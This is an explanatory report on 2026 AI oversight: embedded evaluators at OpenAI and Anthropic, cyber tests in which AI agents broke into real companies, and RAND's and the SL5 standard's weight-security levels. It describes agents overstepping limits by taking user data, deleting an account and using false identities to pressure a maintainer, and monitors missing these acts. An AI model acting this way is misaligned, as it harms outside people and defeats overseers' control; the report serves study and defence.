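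Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the terms as a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors really have employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week he saw outside auditors haggling with OpenAI over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. The researchers have a grievance against OpenAI, but they saw the negotiations as employees.

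OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. OpenAI is defending the agreements as a first step, but its answers don't show that the pledge has been kept. An OpenAI researcher studying misbehaving models could presumably question any colleague and read the relevant Slack channels, so the agreements fail METR's test of comparable access. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assignment is "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed.

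### Trade secrets and small teams

The companies worry that embedded evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR has no access to model architecture at Anthropic, which removes part of the risk. Attackers could also steal secrets from an evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but future attackers might target the notes of its staff working inside Anthropic.

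Some information is both commercially valuable and necessary for judging risk. To explain why a model learned to hide its errors, an evaluator may have to describe how the company rewards models in training, which a competitor would like to know. The companies have discussed having an employee watch evaluators at work and forbidding evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

Both measures would protect secrets but weaken the evaluation somewhat. Staff may speak less freely with a minder in the room. Limiting evaluators to one company at a time would also undermine one of Apollo's main arguments for outside evaluators, that they can pool rare expertise and spread it across several developers. A milder rule could restrict individuals rather than the whole organisation, so METR could serve both companies with different people.

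Even with good access, the teams are small. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. He argued that employee-level access gives six people so many documents that many will go unread. The comparison also fails because Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot remove its examiners.

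Larger teams would need more funding. METR has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months and can afford to decline the companies' fees, but other evaluators may not. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluation still lacks a viable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). More than 200 researchers have asked in an open letter for fully independent assessments, broad access to models and protection for auditors from company retaliation.

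More access and more people would not by themselves give evaluators reliable methods, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers have not yet learned to evaluate even the simplest AI well. She added that results become less reliable when researchers evaluate groups of agents rather than single models. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had this problem. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that good ways to understand what many agents are doing together did not yet exist, so even complete records of that week would have left the investigators dependent on AI summaries they did not fully trust.

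## Cyber tests that reached real companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a hacking test. Two days later, Anthropic started checking the records of its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also entered outside companies' systems in tests involving the same contractor, Irregular. In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its tests had tried to deceive real people.

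Hacking tests usually run with a model's safeguards off, so a test with a live internet connection can cause the harm that the testers meant only to measure.

### Two kinds of open connection

ComplexDiscovery describes Irregular as a security-testing company in Tel Aviv whose clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Irregular built the simulated networks for Anthropic's capture-the-flag tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the access was unintentional.

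AISI configured and ran its own test and deliberately left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools. It ran a challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, AISI counted a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

| Model | Who built the test | When it happened | Who noticed | Made public | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Irregular | April at the earliest | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July | Took a company's user data and deleted an account |
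| Claude Mythos 5 | Irregular | April at the earliest | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July | Malicious software ran on 15 systems; the model entered a security company's database |
| Anthropic research model | Irregular | April at the earliest | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July | Broke into one company's application |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Irregular | January | Anthropic, August | 9 September | Took over an outsider's machine and read one person's details |
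| OpenAI model | Irregular | By 29 July | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August | Broke into a website and used credentials it found |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | 25 to 28 July | AISI, 28 July | 4 August | None found |

Anthropic's first description understated what Opus 4.7 had done. In July, the company said the model had extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows. In September, Anthropic added that the model had also downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user's account.

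The victim was a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in Irregular's test. Irregular says that models from a few of its customers were involved in this incident, and its spokesperson linked Meta's case to the issue that Anthropic had disclosed. Opus 4.7 also found user accounts on the company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. Models from different developers may therefore have broken into the same poorly protected company.

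Irregular traces all its customers' disclosures to a single test scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that each of the three July incidents arose in a different scenario and that the open connection was their common cause.

In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of 35 runs. These runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

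### Months without detection

Anthropic acted quickly once it began its review on 23 July. It stopped all its hacking tests that day, identified three incidents the next day and began notifying the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic was slow to detect the incidents. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, complained in a letter to the company that the earliest one had gone undetected for roughly three months. The office also wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This criticism is fair, and the fourth incident, a January break-in, strengthens it. Anthropic's July search of 141,006 runs missed the break-in, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts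 and found nothing else as serious.

Irregular says that the incidents were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's July count of six bad runs in 141,006 works out at about 1 in 23,500. But Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a typical release. If each of 5,000 runs had a 1 in 23,500 chance of hitting a real target, the chance of at least one break-in would be

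1 − (1 − 1/23,500)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 19%

Over ten releases it would be about 88%. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because four of the six bad runs hit the same company and so were not independent. Even so, a tester running this many simulations should expect rare failures.

### Anthropic's change of explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. It reasoned that the models had been misled about the internet connection and had often written that their surroundings were simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. It now also blamed the models' biased reasoning, which explained away evidence that a target was real, and their reckless willingness to do harm to finish a task.

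Much of the evidence came from replays, in which Anthropic restarted a model from a point in the recorded transcript, changed what it saw and counted how often it carried on. Opus 4.7 accessed or attacked the real company's system in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, nearly all of it reading rather than tampering, and a blunt note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had already accepted that the company was real, but it had not seen a clear statement that the company was off limits.

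Mythos 5 was more worrying. Stronger hints that it was on the real internet made it more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In July, Anthropic had also found it somewhat reassuring that its research model stopped attacking once it concluded that its target was real. In replays from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been luck.

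Anthropic traced part of the problem to a choice it made in training. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and one version without them. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. The company now considers this a mistake. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Anthropic's newer models did so in about a third, which is still far too often for a tester to rely on the model's own restraint.

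### What a contained test needs

Isolation is the most basic requirement. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic says it now asks outside testers to run hacking tests in a sealed computing environment by default. The environment's only outside connection should be to the model, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. Some testing software already works roughly this way. Every environment in METR's tool starts without internet access, according to METR's *Isolation Levels*.

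Checking a fictional company's name once, at the design stage, is not enough. Irregular had looked for real companies with the same name and missed an obscure website. It also points out that people keep registering new domains, so a name that was unregistered last year may belong to somebody today.

The tester should also confirm that the task has a legitimate solution, because an agent that can't succeed within the rules is more likely to look for a way around them. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. *Configuration Validation*, a guide to the British government testing tool Inspect Cyber, recommends automatically running a known solution through each test. It gives the example of a change to Kali Linux, an operating system popular with security testers, that made many tests impossible without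 their designers knowing.

Models also need a way to abandon a task. In January, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the run going. The model then broke into an outsider's machine. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and offered it a way to quit without penalty, the model accepted every time within four turns of losing its original target.

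The instructions have to state an agreed scope: which systems the model may attack, what it may do to them and where the network boundary lies. Anthropic recommends writing "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The prohibition still applies if someone has misconfigured the network, but the claim of no access would then be false and would give the model a reason to treat real systems as fake. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI's prompt named the permitted networks and some forbidden systems but did not explain how agents could use the open internet.

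A person or program also has to watch the test while it runs and be able to stop it. AISI shut everything down within about an hour of its first alert, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, because nobody was watching the test itself. Hacking tests are difficult to monitor live because nearly everything the model does looks like an attack, including what the tester asked for.

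Reading a model's reasoning does not always help a monitor detect problems. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anthropic says its newer live monitor, which blocks an action before it takes effect, catches these behaviours reliably, but the company tested its own product on incidents it already knew about.

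Finally, the tester has to tell the people affected, who may need to change passwords or warn their own users. Before publishing, AISI notified GitHub, the code-hosting service its agents had used. GitHub helped remove what the agents had left behind and inform the users they had contacted. Anthropic's August list covers isolation, checks, scope and monitoring in detail but sets no deadline for notifying victims.

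### New conditions for outside testers

Anthropic announced on 31 August that outside hacking tests of unreleased models had resumed after a halt of "several weeks", according to Reuters. Every organisation that tests such models with reduced hacking safeguards must now commit to the new practices, which Anthropic says it also follows internally. AISI decided that its staff must justify internet access for each test, rather than having it by default. It is also auditing its past evaluations and building live monitoring.

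OpenAI's statement of 4 August was less definite and contained no finished rules. The company promised to review "in the coming weeks" how it agrees the scope of outside tests, handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets rules for monitoring, stopping and reporting. It also planned to bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and rival developers to discuss shared practices.

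Anthropic and METR agreed on an independent investigation of the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research is separate from this investigation.

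The new conditions protect the public. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments, and the people whose data the models took had never agreed to be part of a test. The conditions are also fairly narrow. They don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards, so anyone can still examine the public versions.

Real attackers use the internet, so Irregular argues that cyber tests without it are less realistic, which could make a dangerous model look weaker than it is. AISI's later test of GPT-6 Astra simulated the internet instead, but the model often reasoned that it was in a simulation.

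The checks also take time that testers rarely have. Irregular usually has to finish an evaluation in 48 to 72 hours, while Anthropic would like partners to probe the sealed environment "at length" before testing begins. Unless developers extend the evaluation period, these checks will leave less time for testing. The pause probably also reduced the time for outside testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched the day after announcing that outside tests had resumed.

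The protection seems worth these drawbacks, provided that developers lengthen the tests to make room for the checks. Outside scrutiny also makes testing safer, since Anthropic found the January break-in only because it was preparing records for METR. A harder problem is that the developer now has a say in how its evaluators work. When an evaluator wants internet access for an unreleased Claude model, Anthropic works with the evaluator to decide whether they could reliably catch and stop a run that went out of scope. A company could use that discretion to refuse a test it expected to be embarrassing. Published criteria for granting access would let an evaluator challenge a refusal that had little to do with safety.

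## RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard

Anyone who stole the weights of GPT-6 Astra could run the attacks that the British institute saw in its tests, with no classifiers to block them. The terms commonly used to discuss preventing such a theft come from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report sorts possible attackers into five classes, lists 38 ways they could get at a model's weights, and describes five security levels, one for each class.

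RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked for frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff, and six were government specialists in information security. The others came from the security industry, had once worked at frontier AI companies, or specialised in insider threats. RAND also searched academic papers, government documents, security reports and the press for real attacks. It considered only the theft of weights and left out dangers such as poisoned training data.

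### Five classes of attacker

RAND classifies an attack by the resources behind it, which it calls operational capacity (OC).

| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget | What they start with | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with limited professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone | One broadly skilled person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
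| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; insiders have far less money and skill, but they have access | SL3 |
| OC4 | Intelligence agencies on standard operations | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | SL4 |
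| OC5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

The budget covers a single operation and excludes the attacker's earlier spending. An OC4 operation has about $100,000 for each of its 100 people. That would be too little to do much if they had to develop all their tools from scratch, but a state can reuse tools from previous operations.

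RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. A state could therefore still steal the weights of a developer at SL4, but probably only if it made the theft one of its few top priorities.

RAND puts employees in the same class as criminal gangs because it found that defending against either takes about the same investment, although the measures differ. SL2 is not meant to stop insiders.

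RAND also gives less assurance at its highest level. It says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" a criminal syndicate or an insider, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

An attack vector is a method that brings an attacker closer to the weights. RAND included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully, or if several experts said that secret examples existed. It also included some newer methods, such as attacks through prompts, that most experts who commented thought likely. The table gives one vector from each of RAND's nine groups, with its feasibility score for each class of attacker.

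| Group | Number of vectors | Example | Scores, OC1 to OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a known flaw in software that the company has not updated | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a coding error in the login system | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
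| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights | 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Sending a model a prompt that makes its computer run malicious code | 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from equipment, such as radio emissions | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 |
| Physical access | 7 | Leaving a rigged portable device on the premises | 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 |
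| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Planting malicious code in software that the company builds on | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 |

Some of these attacks are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

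RAND gives top-priority state operations the highest score on 20 of the 38 attack vectors and never gives amateurs more than 3. Nine vectors score 1 for every attacker below OC4 but higher for at least one class of state operation (RAND's text counts eight). A company that plans only for criminals could overlook all nine, which include armed break-ins and getting a spy hired as an employee.

### What the scores mean

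A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for an amateur or a lone professional, 4 (60% to 80%) for a criminal syndicate or a standard intelligence operation, and 5 for a top-priority state operation.

RAND used the scores to help place each defence, generally at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack it is meant to stop. Bribery, for example, first scores above 1 at OC3, and SL3 is the first level at which RAND calls for a programme to detect disloyal employees.

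RAND counts an attack as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. If a theft takes three steps and each works 70% of the time, the whole theft succeeds only about 34% of the time (0.7³). RAND assumed the target was an average technology company with SL1 security, so the scores do not describe a well-defended developer.

On the other hand, each score is for a single operation, and a popular target will face many. Suppose ten attackers each have a 10% chance, which would earn a score of 1. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

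1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The scores are expert judgements, not measured success rates. RAND asked experts for estimates, showed them draft scores, and revised the scores after further comments and workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or descriptions instead of numbers. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about state attackers, so the scores are least reliable for the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

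Counting publicly known attacks would not have solved this problem, because the resulting rate would have been too low. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

The scores also date from 2024, before AI models could carry out long attacks by themselves, so some of the scores for weaker attackers are probably already too low. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy cost well under $1,000, the budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker. An amateur can't buy the version that the British institute tested, but may soon be able to download an open model with similar skills.

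### How the defences work together

SL1 consists mostly of good commercial security products, and SL2 of doing the basics thoroughly, such as installing updates quickly and requiring a physical security key to log in. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

A company can't guard model weights if it doesn't know where they are, so at SL2 it keeps them only on servers, never on laptops, and tracks every copy. At SL3, it stores them centrally on dedicated machines. This reduces the number of copies, so a thief can't find a forgotten checkpoint on a poorly protected research server, and the security team has fewer places to watch.

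At SL3, researchers work with the model through a narrow interface, a program that offers a few simple operations and makes it hard to copy the weights. A researcher might submit data for further training and get back only test scores. If someone steals her password, the thief is limited to the same operations. The program has to be small, because a flaw in it could give an attacker access to the weights. SL4 replaces software with specialised hardware at external connections and adds a hardware limit on how fast data can leave.

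**Encryption in use.** Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. An attacker who controls the host computer could then read them from memory. Confidential computing, an SL4 measure, keeps the weights encrypted until they reach a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read. The owner of the encryption key releases it only after the hardware provides cryptographic proof that it is running approved software.

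RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this technology was an important next step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. It does not stop an authorised employee from misusing approved software, so a company also needs the narrow interface.

**Two-person approval.** At SL3, sensitive operations need the consent of more than one person. A spy then has to recruit two employees, or impersonate two, instead of one. This works best when few people can give consent. Suppose *n* people can, and each has an independent chance *q* of being disloyal or of losing control of their account during the year. The chance that at least two are compromised is

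1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ − *nq*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹

If each of 50 people has a 1% chance of being compromised, there is about a 39% chance that at least one is compromised and a 9% chance that at least two are. With ten people, the figures fall to about 10% and 0.4%. Real risks are not fully independent, because a bribed employee can tell a spy which colleague to approach next.

**Device control.** An attacker can compromise an honest employee's computer without her knowledge, as the LastPass case showed. SL4 allows only a short list of approved programs on machines with access to the weights, and it bans other devices from the area around the weights. These rules would keep out the $180 cable if staff followed them.

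**Insider programmes.** From SL3, the company looks for signs that an employee might steal or leak. RAND's SL3 list also includes a programme for staff to report security risks. At SL4, the company occasionally tests employees' integrity. It must also vet investors and others with influence over it, because a state might exert pressure through them.

At SL5, weights that are not in production use stay on a network with no outside connection. A remote hacker needs an insider, infected equipment or some other way in. RAND still gave top-priority state operations a score of 4 for getting into isolated networks, so isolation alone is not enough.

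**Outside attack exercises.** SL2 requires external reviews. SL3 adds an elite outside team that can see the system's design and code and tries to steal from it, including by acting as a disloyal employee. SL4 adds deliberate attempts to extract the weights and requires testers who have dealt with intelligence agencies. These exercises can reveal where practice differs from written policy, but the testers also learn where those gaps are, so the company has to trust them.

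RAND stresses that heavy spending on one kind of defence does not make up for neglecting another. Even perfect encryption does not protect the weights if an unencrypted copy also exists. RAND requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, in case some fail.

The word "independent" is important. Suppose an attacker gets through any one layer 20% of the time. If the layers really are independent, the attacker gets through two layers 4% of the time, four layers 0.16% of the time and eight layers about three times in a million. Now suppose there is a 1% chance of a single flaw that defeats every layer, such as a corrupt administrator who controls them all. With *n* layers the attacker's chance becomes

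0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2ⁿ

That is about 5% for two layers, 1.2% for four and 1% for eight. Going from four layers to eight hardly helps until the company removes the shared weakness.

### The SL5 standard

In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. Their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out what companies would have to start on now to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The first draft, version 0.1, is dated March 2026 and appeared as a preprint in May.

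The draft has 43 controls, or security requirements, in ten families such as access control, personnel security and supply chain. Nearly all come from NIST SP 800-53, a widely used American catalogue. Thiergart and colleagues kept the wording of each control and added guidance for AI developers, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what is new. The draft is far from complete because they started with the requirements that take longest to meet.

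The chips now on sale fall short of SL5. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection depends partly on the host computer's main processor, and manufacturers' security claims don't cover physical attacks. Chip designers have to build in security features before sending a design to be manufactured, so AI companies need to tell chip makers what they want years in advance.

**Facilities.** The draft borrows from the rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle secret material. These rooms generally have no windows or wireless devices, are shielded against leaking radio signals, and have double doors that stop one person from following another inside. A company can't easily add all this to a finished data centre. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that, outside classified settings, current data-centre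 standards rarely require enough protection against leaking signals.

**Staff.** The draft sorts jobs into five tiers by how much access they give to protected models. People in the lowest tier get new background checks every 18 months, and people in the highest every 13 months. Employees in the third tier must report foreign contacts, and those in the fourth must give notice of travel. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough against the most capable states, so companies may need government help.

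Suppose a researcher wants to train a protected model further on new data. She writes her code on a network with no connection to the internet. After someone has tested the code and the company has cryptographically signed it, it can run in a "weight enclave", an isolated part of that network that holds the weights. Nobody may write code interactively inside the enclave. Results leave over a connection that is deliberately too slow to carry the weights. AI models can still write and run experimental code quickly outside the enclave.

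This arrangement can't support a public service, because nothing outside can connect to the network. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that is close to automating AI research and would earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it. It could keep that model on the isolated network and serve customers with a less sensitive one.

Only employees in the highest tier may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. Every terminal on the isolated network has to be in one of these rooms, so read literally, the rules would require most researchers to be in the highest tier or have a constant escort. The same would apply to outside evaluators, such as METR's staff at Anthropic.

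The draft has other weak points, some of which Thiergart and colleagues list as open questions. It lets a company's own chief security officer certify that the company's buildings meet the standard. Nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model. The draft treats a model that might steal its own weights as a kind of insider, but does not yet include defences specifically against it.

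RAND has since become more optimistic about one part of the problem. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 buildings that only run trained models, and says companies could build them today with proven technology. Data diodes would let information pass in only one direction, and mathematical proofs would check the most important components. The buildings would have limited connections, fixed software and very little physical access.

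RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This conflicts with its 2024 judgement less than it seems to, because running a finished model is much simpler than training one or serving the public. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its claim has not yet been tested in practice.

### Protecting know-how

A rival that learns how a company trains its models can use that knowledge in every model it builds afterwards, if it has enough chips and data, whereas stealing weights gives it only one model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) applies RAND's earlier method to this knowledge. It identifies 44 attack vectors in nine groups and proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker.

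Know-how is harder to guard than model weights. A company can keep the weights on a few machines, but an idea for better training may fit into a few lines of code and will leave traces in source code, documents, chat messages and test results. A visitor could see it on a screen, and an engineer can remember it and use it at her next job. The slow connection around a weight enclave gives such ideas almost no protection, because they contain so little data.

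Researchers can use model weights through a narrow interface without seeing them, but they need know-how to do their work, because it is hard to improve a training method without understanding it.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means limiting each person to the information their job requires. Suppose a new training method combines a way of choosing data, a change to the model's design and a new way of grading its answers. Three teams could each know one part, while a few managers know how the parts fit together. A spy in one team would then get only that team's part, which might be of little use by itself, but a spy who recruited one of the managers would get the whole method.

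ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend ordinary security, and RAND thinks most frontier developers may already have many of these measures. ISL3 adds formal secrecy categories and separate compartments. The two highest levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say which insights need this protection. A company has to weigh each insight's value and potential harm against the cost of protecting it.

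### Research speed, determined states and small companies

RAND's experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would slow research. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or too costly. RAND argues that better interfaces ease this conflict because they let many people use a model without being able to copy it.

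The SL5 Task Force also replies that companies can prepare now and put off most of the daily burden. Once a company has the buildings, chips and procedures, it should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This is sensible, since nobody knows when a model will justify such security. But six months is long compared with recent release cycles, and switching to SL5 cannot protect weights that thieves have already copied.

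Neither reply works as well for know-how. Researchers learn a lot from informal conversation, and teams in separate compartments may repeat each other's mistakes. Compartments can also make a company less safe, because an employee who sees only one part of a project is less likely to notice a danger that arises from the whole, and has less evidence if she wants to report it.

Another objection is that no defence will stop a determined state, and some of RAND's experts said no system could ever be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation. There is some historical support for this view, since attackers have breached American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. Other experts thought SL3 was enough against every attacker. This much disagreement among specialists is a reason not to treat SL5 as a guarantee.

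The objection is stronger against promising perfect security than against trying to improve security. The most capable states can run only a few OC5 operations at a time, so a developer whose model could be stolen only by such an operation would be much safer than one exposed to standard intelligence work. Delaying theft also helps, because a model that takes two years to steal instead of two months will be well behind the frontier by then, although it may still be dangerous.

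SL5 also offers less protection against a company's own government. RAND mostly assumed that the attacker would be a foreign state working in secret, and warned that developers would find it much harder to protect model weights in countries whose intelligence services act against companies within their borders.

Strict security could also entrench the largest companies. A shielded building costs about the same whether its owner has $1 billion or $50 billion in annual revenue, and a small company has little influence over chip makers. The people who shaped these documents also have their own interests. Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, but note that a contributor doesn't necessarily endorse the result. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* identifies Dan Lahav, a co-author of RAND's 2024 report, as the company's chief executive. Demand for security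 testing would grow if developers aimed for higher levels.

Neither scale is mandatory, and RAND says its levels are not a compliance regime. The lower levels rely largely on products that any company can buy. Small developers could also rent space in a secure data centre instead of building one, and companies that rent out such space take part in the task force. Developers that openly release a model have no reason to protect its published weights.

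The risk of entrenchment would grow if governments required companies to follow guidance that is now voluntary. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from July, gives basic recommendations for protecting AI data centres. According to the law-firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the final version may become part of government contracts, as SP 800-53 did. Smaller companies could then lose government customers even if their models posed little danger.

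A rule that applied only to the most dangerous models would avoid much of this, but the SL5 draft lets each company decide which models those are. This protects small developers from needless expense, but it also lets a large developer avoid the expense by setting its threshold high.

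## Anthropic's weight protections and the recorded thefts and leaks

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It adopted the standard as a precaution because it could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, though it had not established that the model needed the protections. The standard has two parts, one covering misuse of the public service and one covering theft of the weights.

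### The ASL-3 controls

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the most important of more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Employees' computers run only approved software. Changes to the most sensitive code need a cryptographic signature and, in some cases, extra reviewers. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though it called this control "preliminary".

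According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, staff with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and the company's systems reject sensitive operations requested from outside approved networks, even if the request has valid credentials.

If a criminal gang sends an engineer an infected file, the malicious program shouldn't run because it isn't on the approved list. If the gang gets her login details some other way, they won't work from the gang's own computers. If it takes control of her laptop, it still needs one of her colleagues to approve a request for the weights, and then it has to get a very large file past the limit on outgoing data.

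In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or in related roles, just inside the 5% to 10% that the standard anticipated.

### Attackers outside the standard

ASL-3 covers attacks by hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state hackers who attack many targets with known methods. It leaves out "sophisticated insiders", state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with similar resources.

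The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. It covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights. The two-person rule applies to them, but Anthropic does not claim it would stop them. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so ASL-3 is weaker on this point despite the similar name.

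Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3. Until then, the exclusion had explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons. The weapons scenarios that worried the company involve many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) than from theft. Anthropic also thought that the employees who could steal the weights added little to the overall risk because there were relatively few of them.

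The first reason is plausible, but the second is weak. A single employee could post the weights online, and then anyone could get an unguarded copy. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak after discovering it, but it can't recall a published file.

### The policy in 2026

Anthropic's original 2023 policy required the company to introduce stricter safeguards, including safeguards against theft, if a model passed a certain level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now separates what it promises to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

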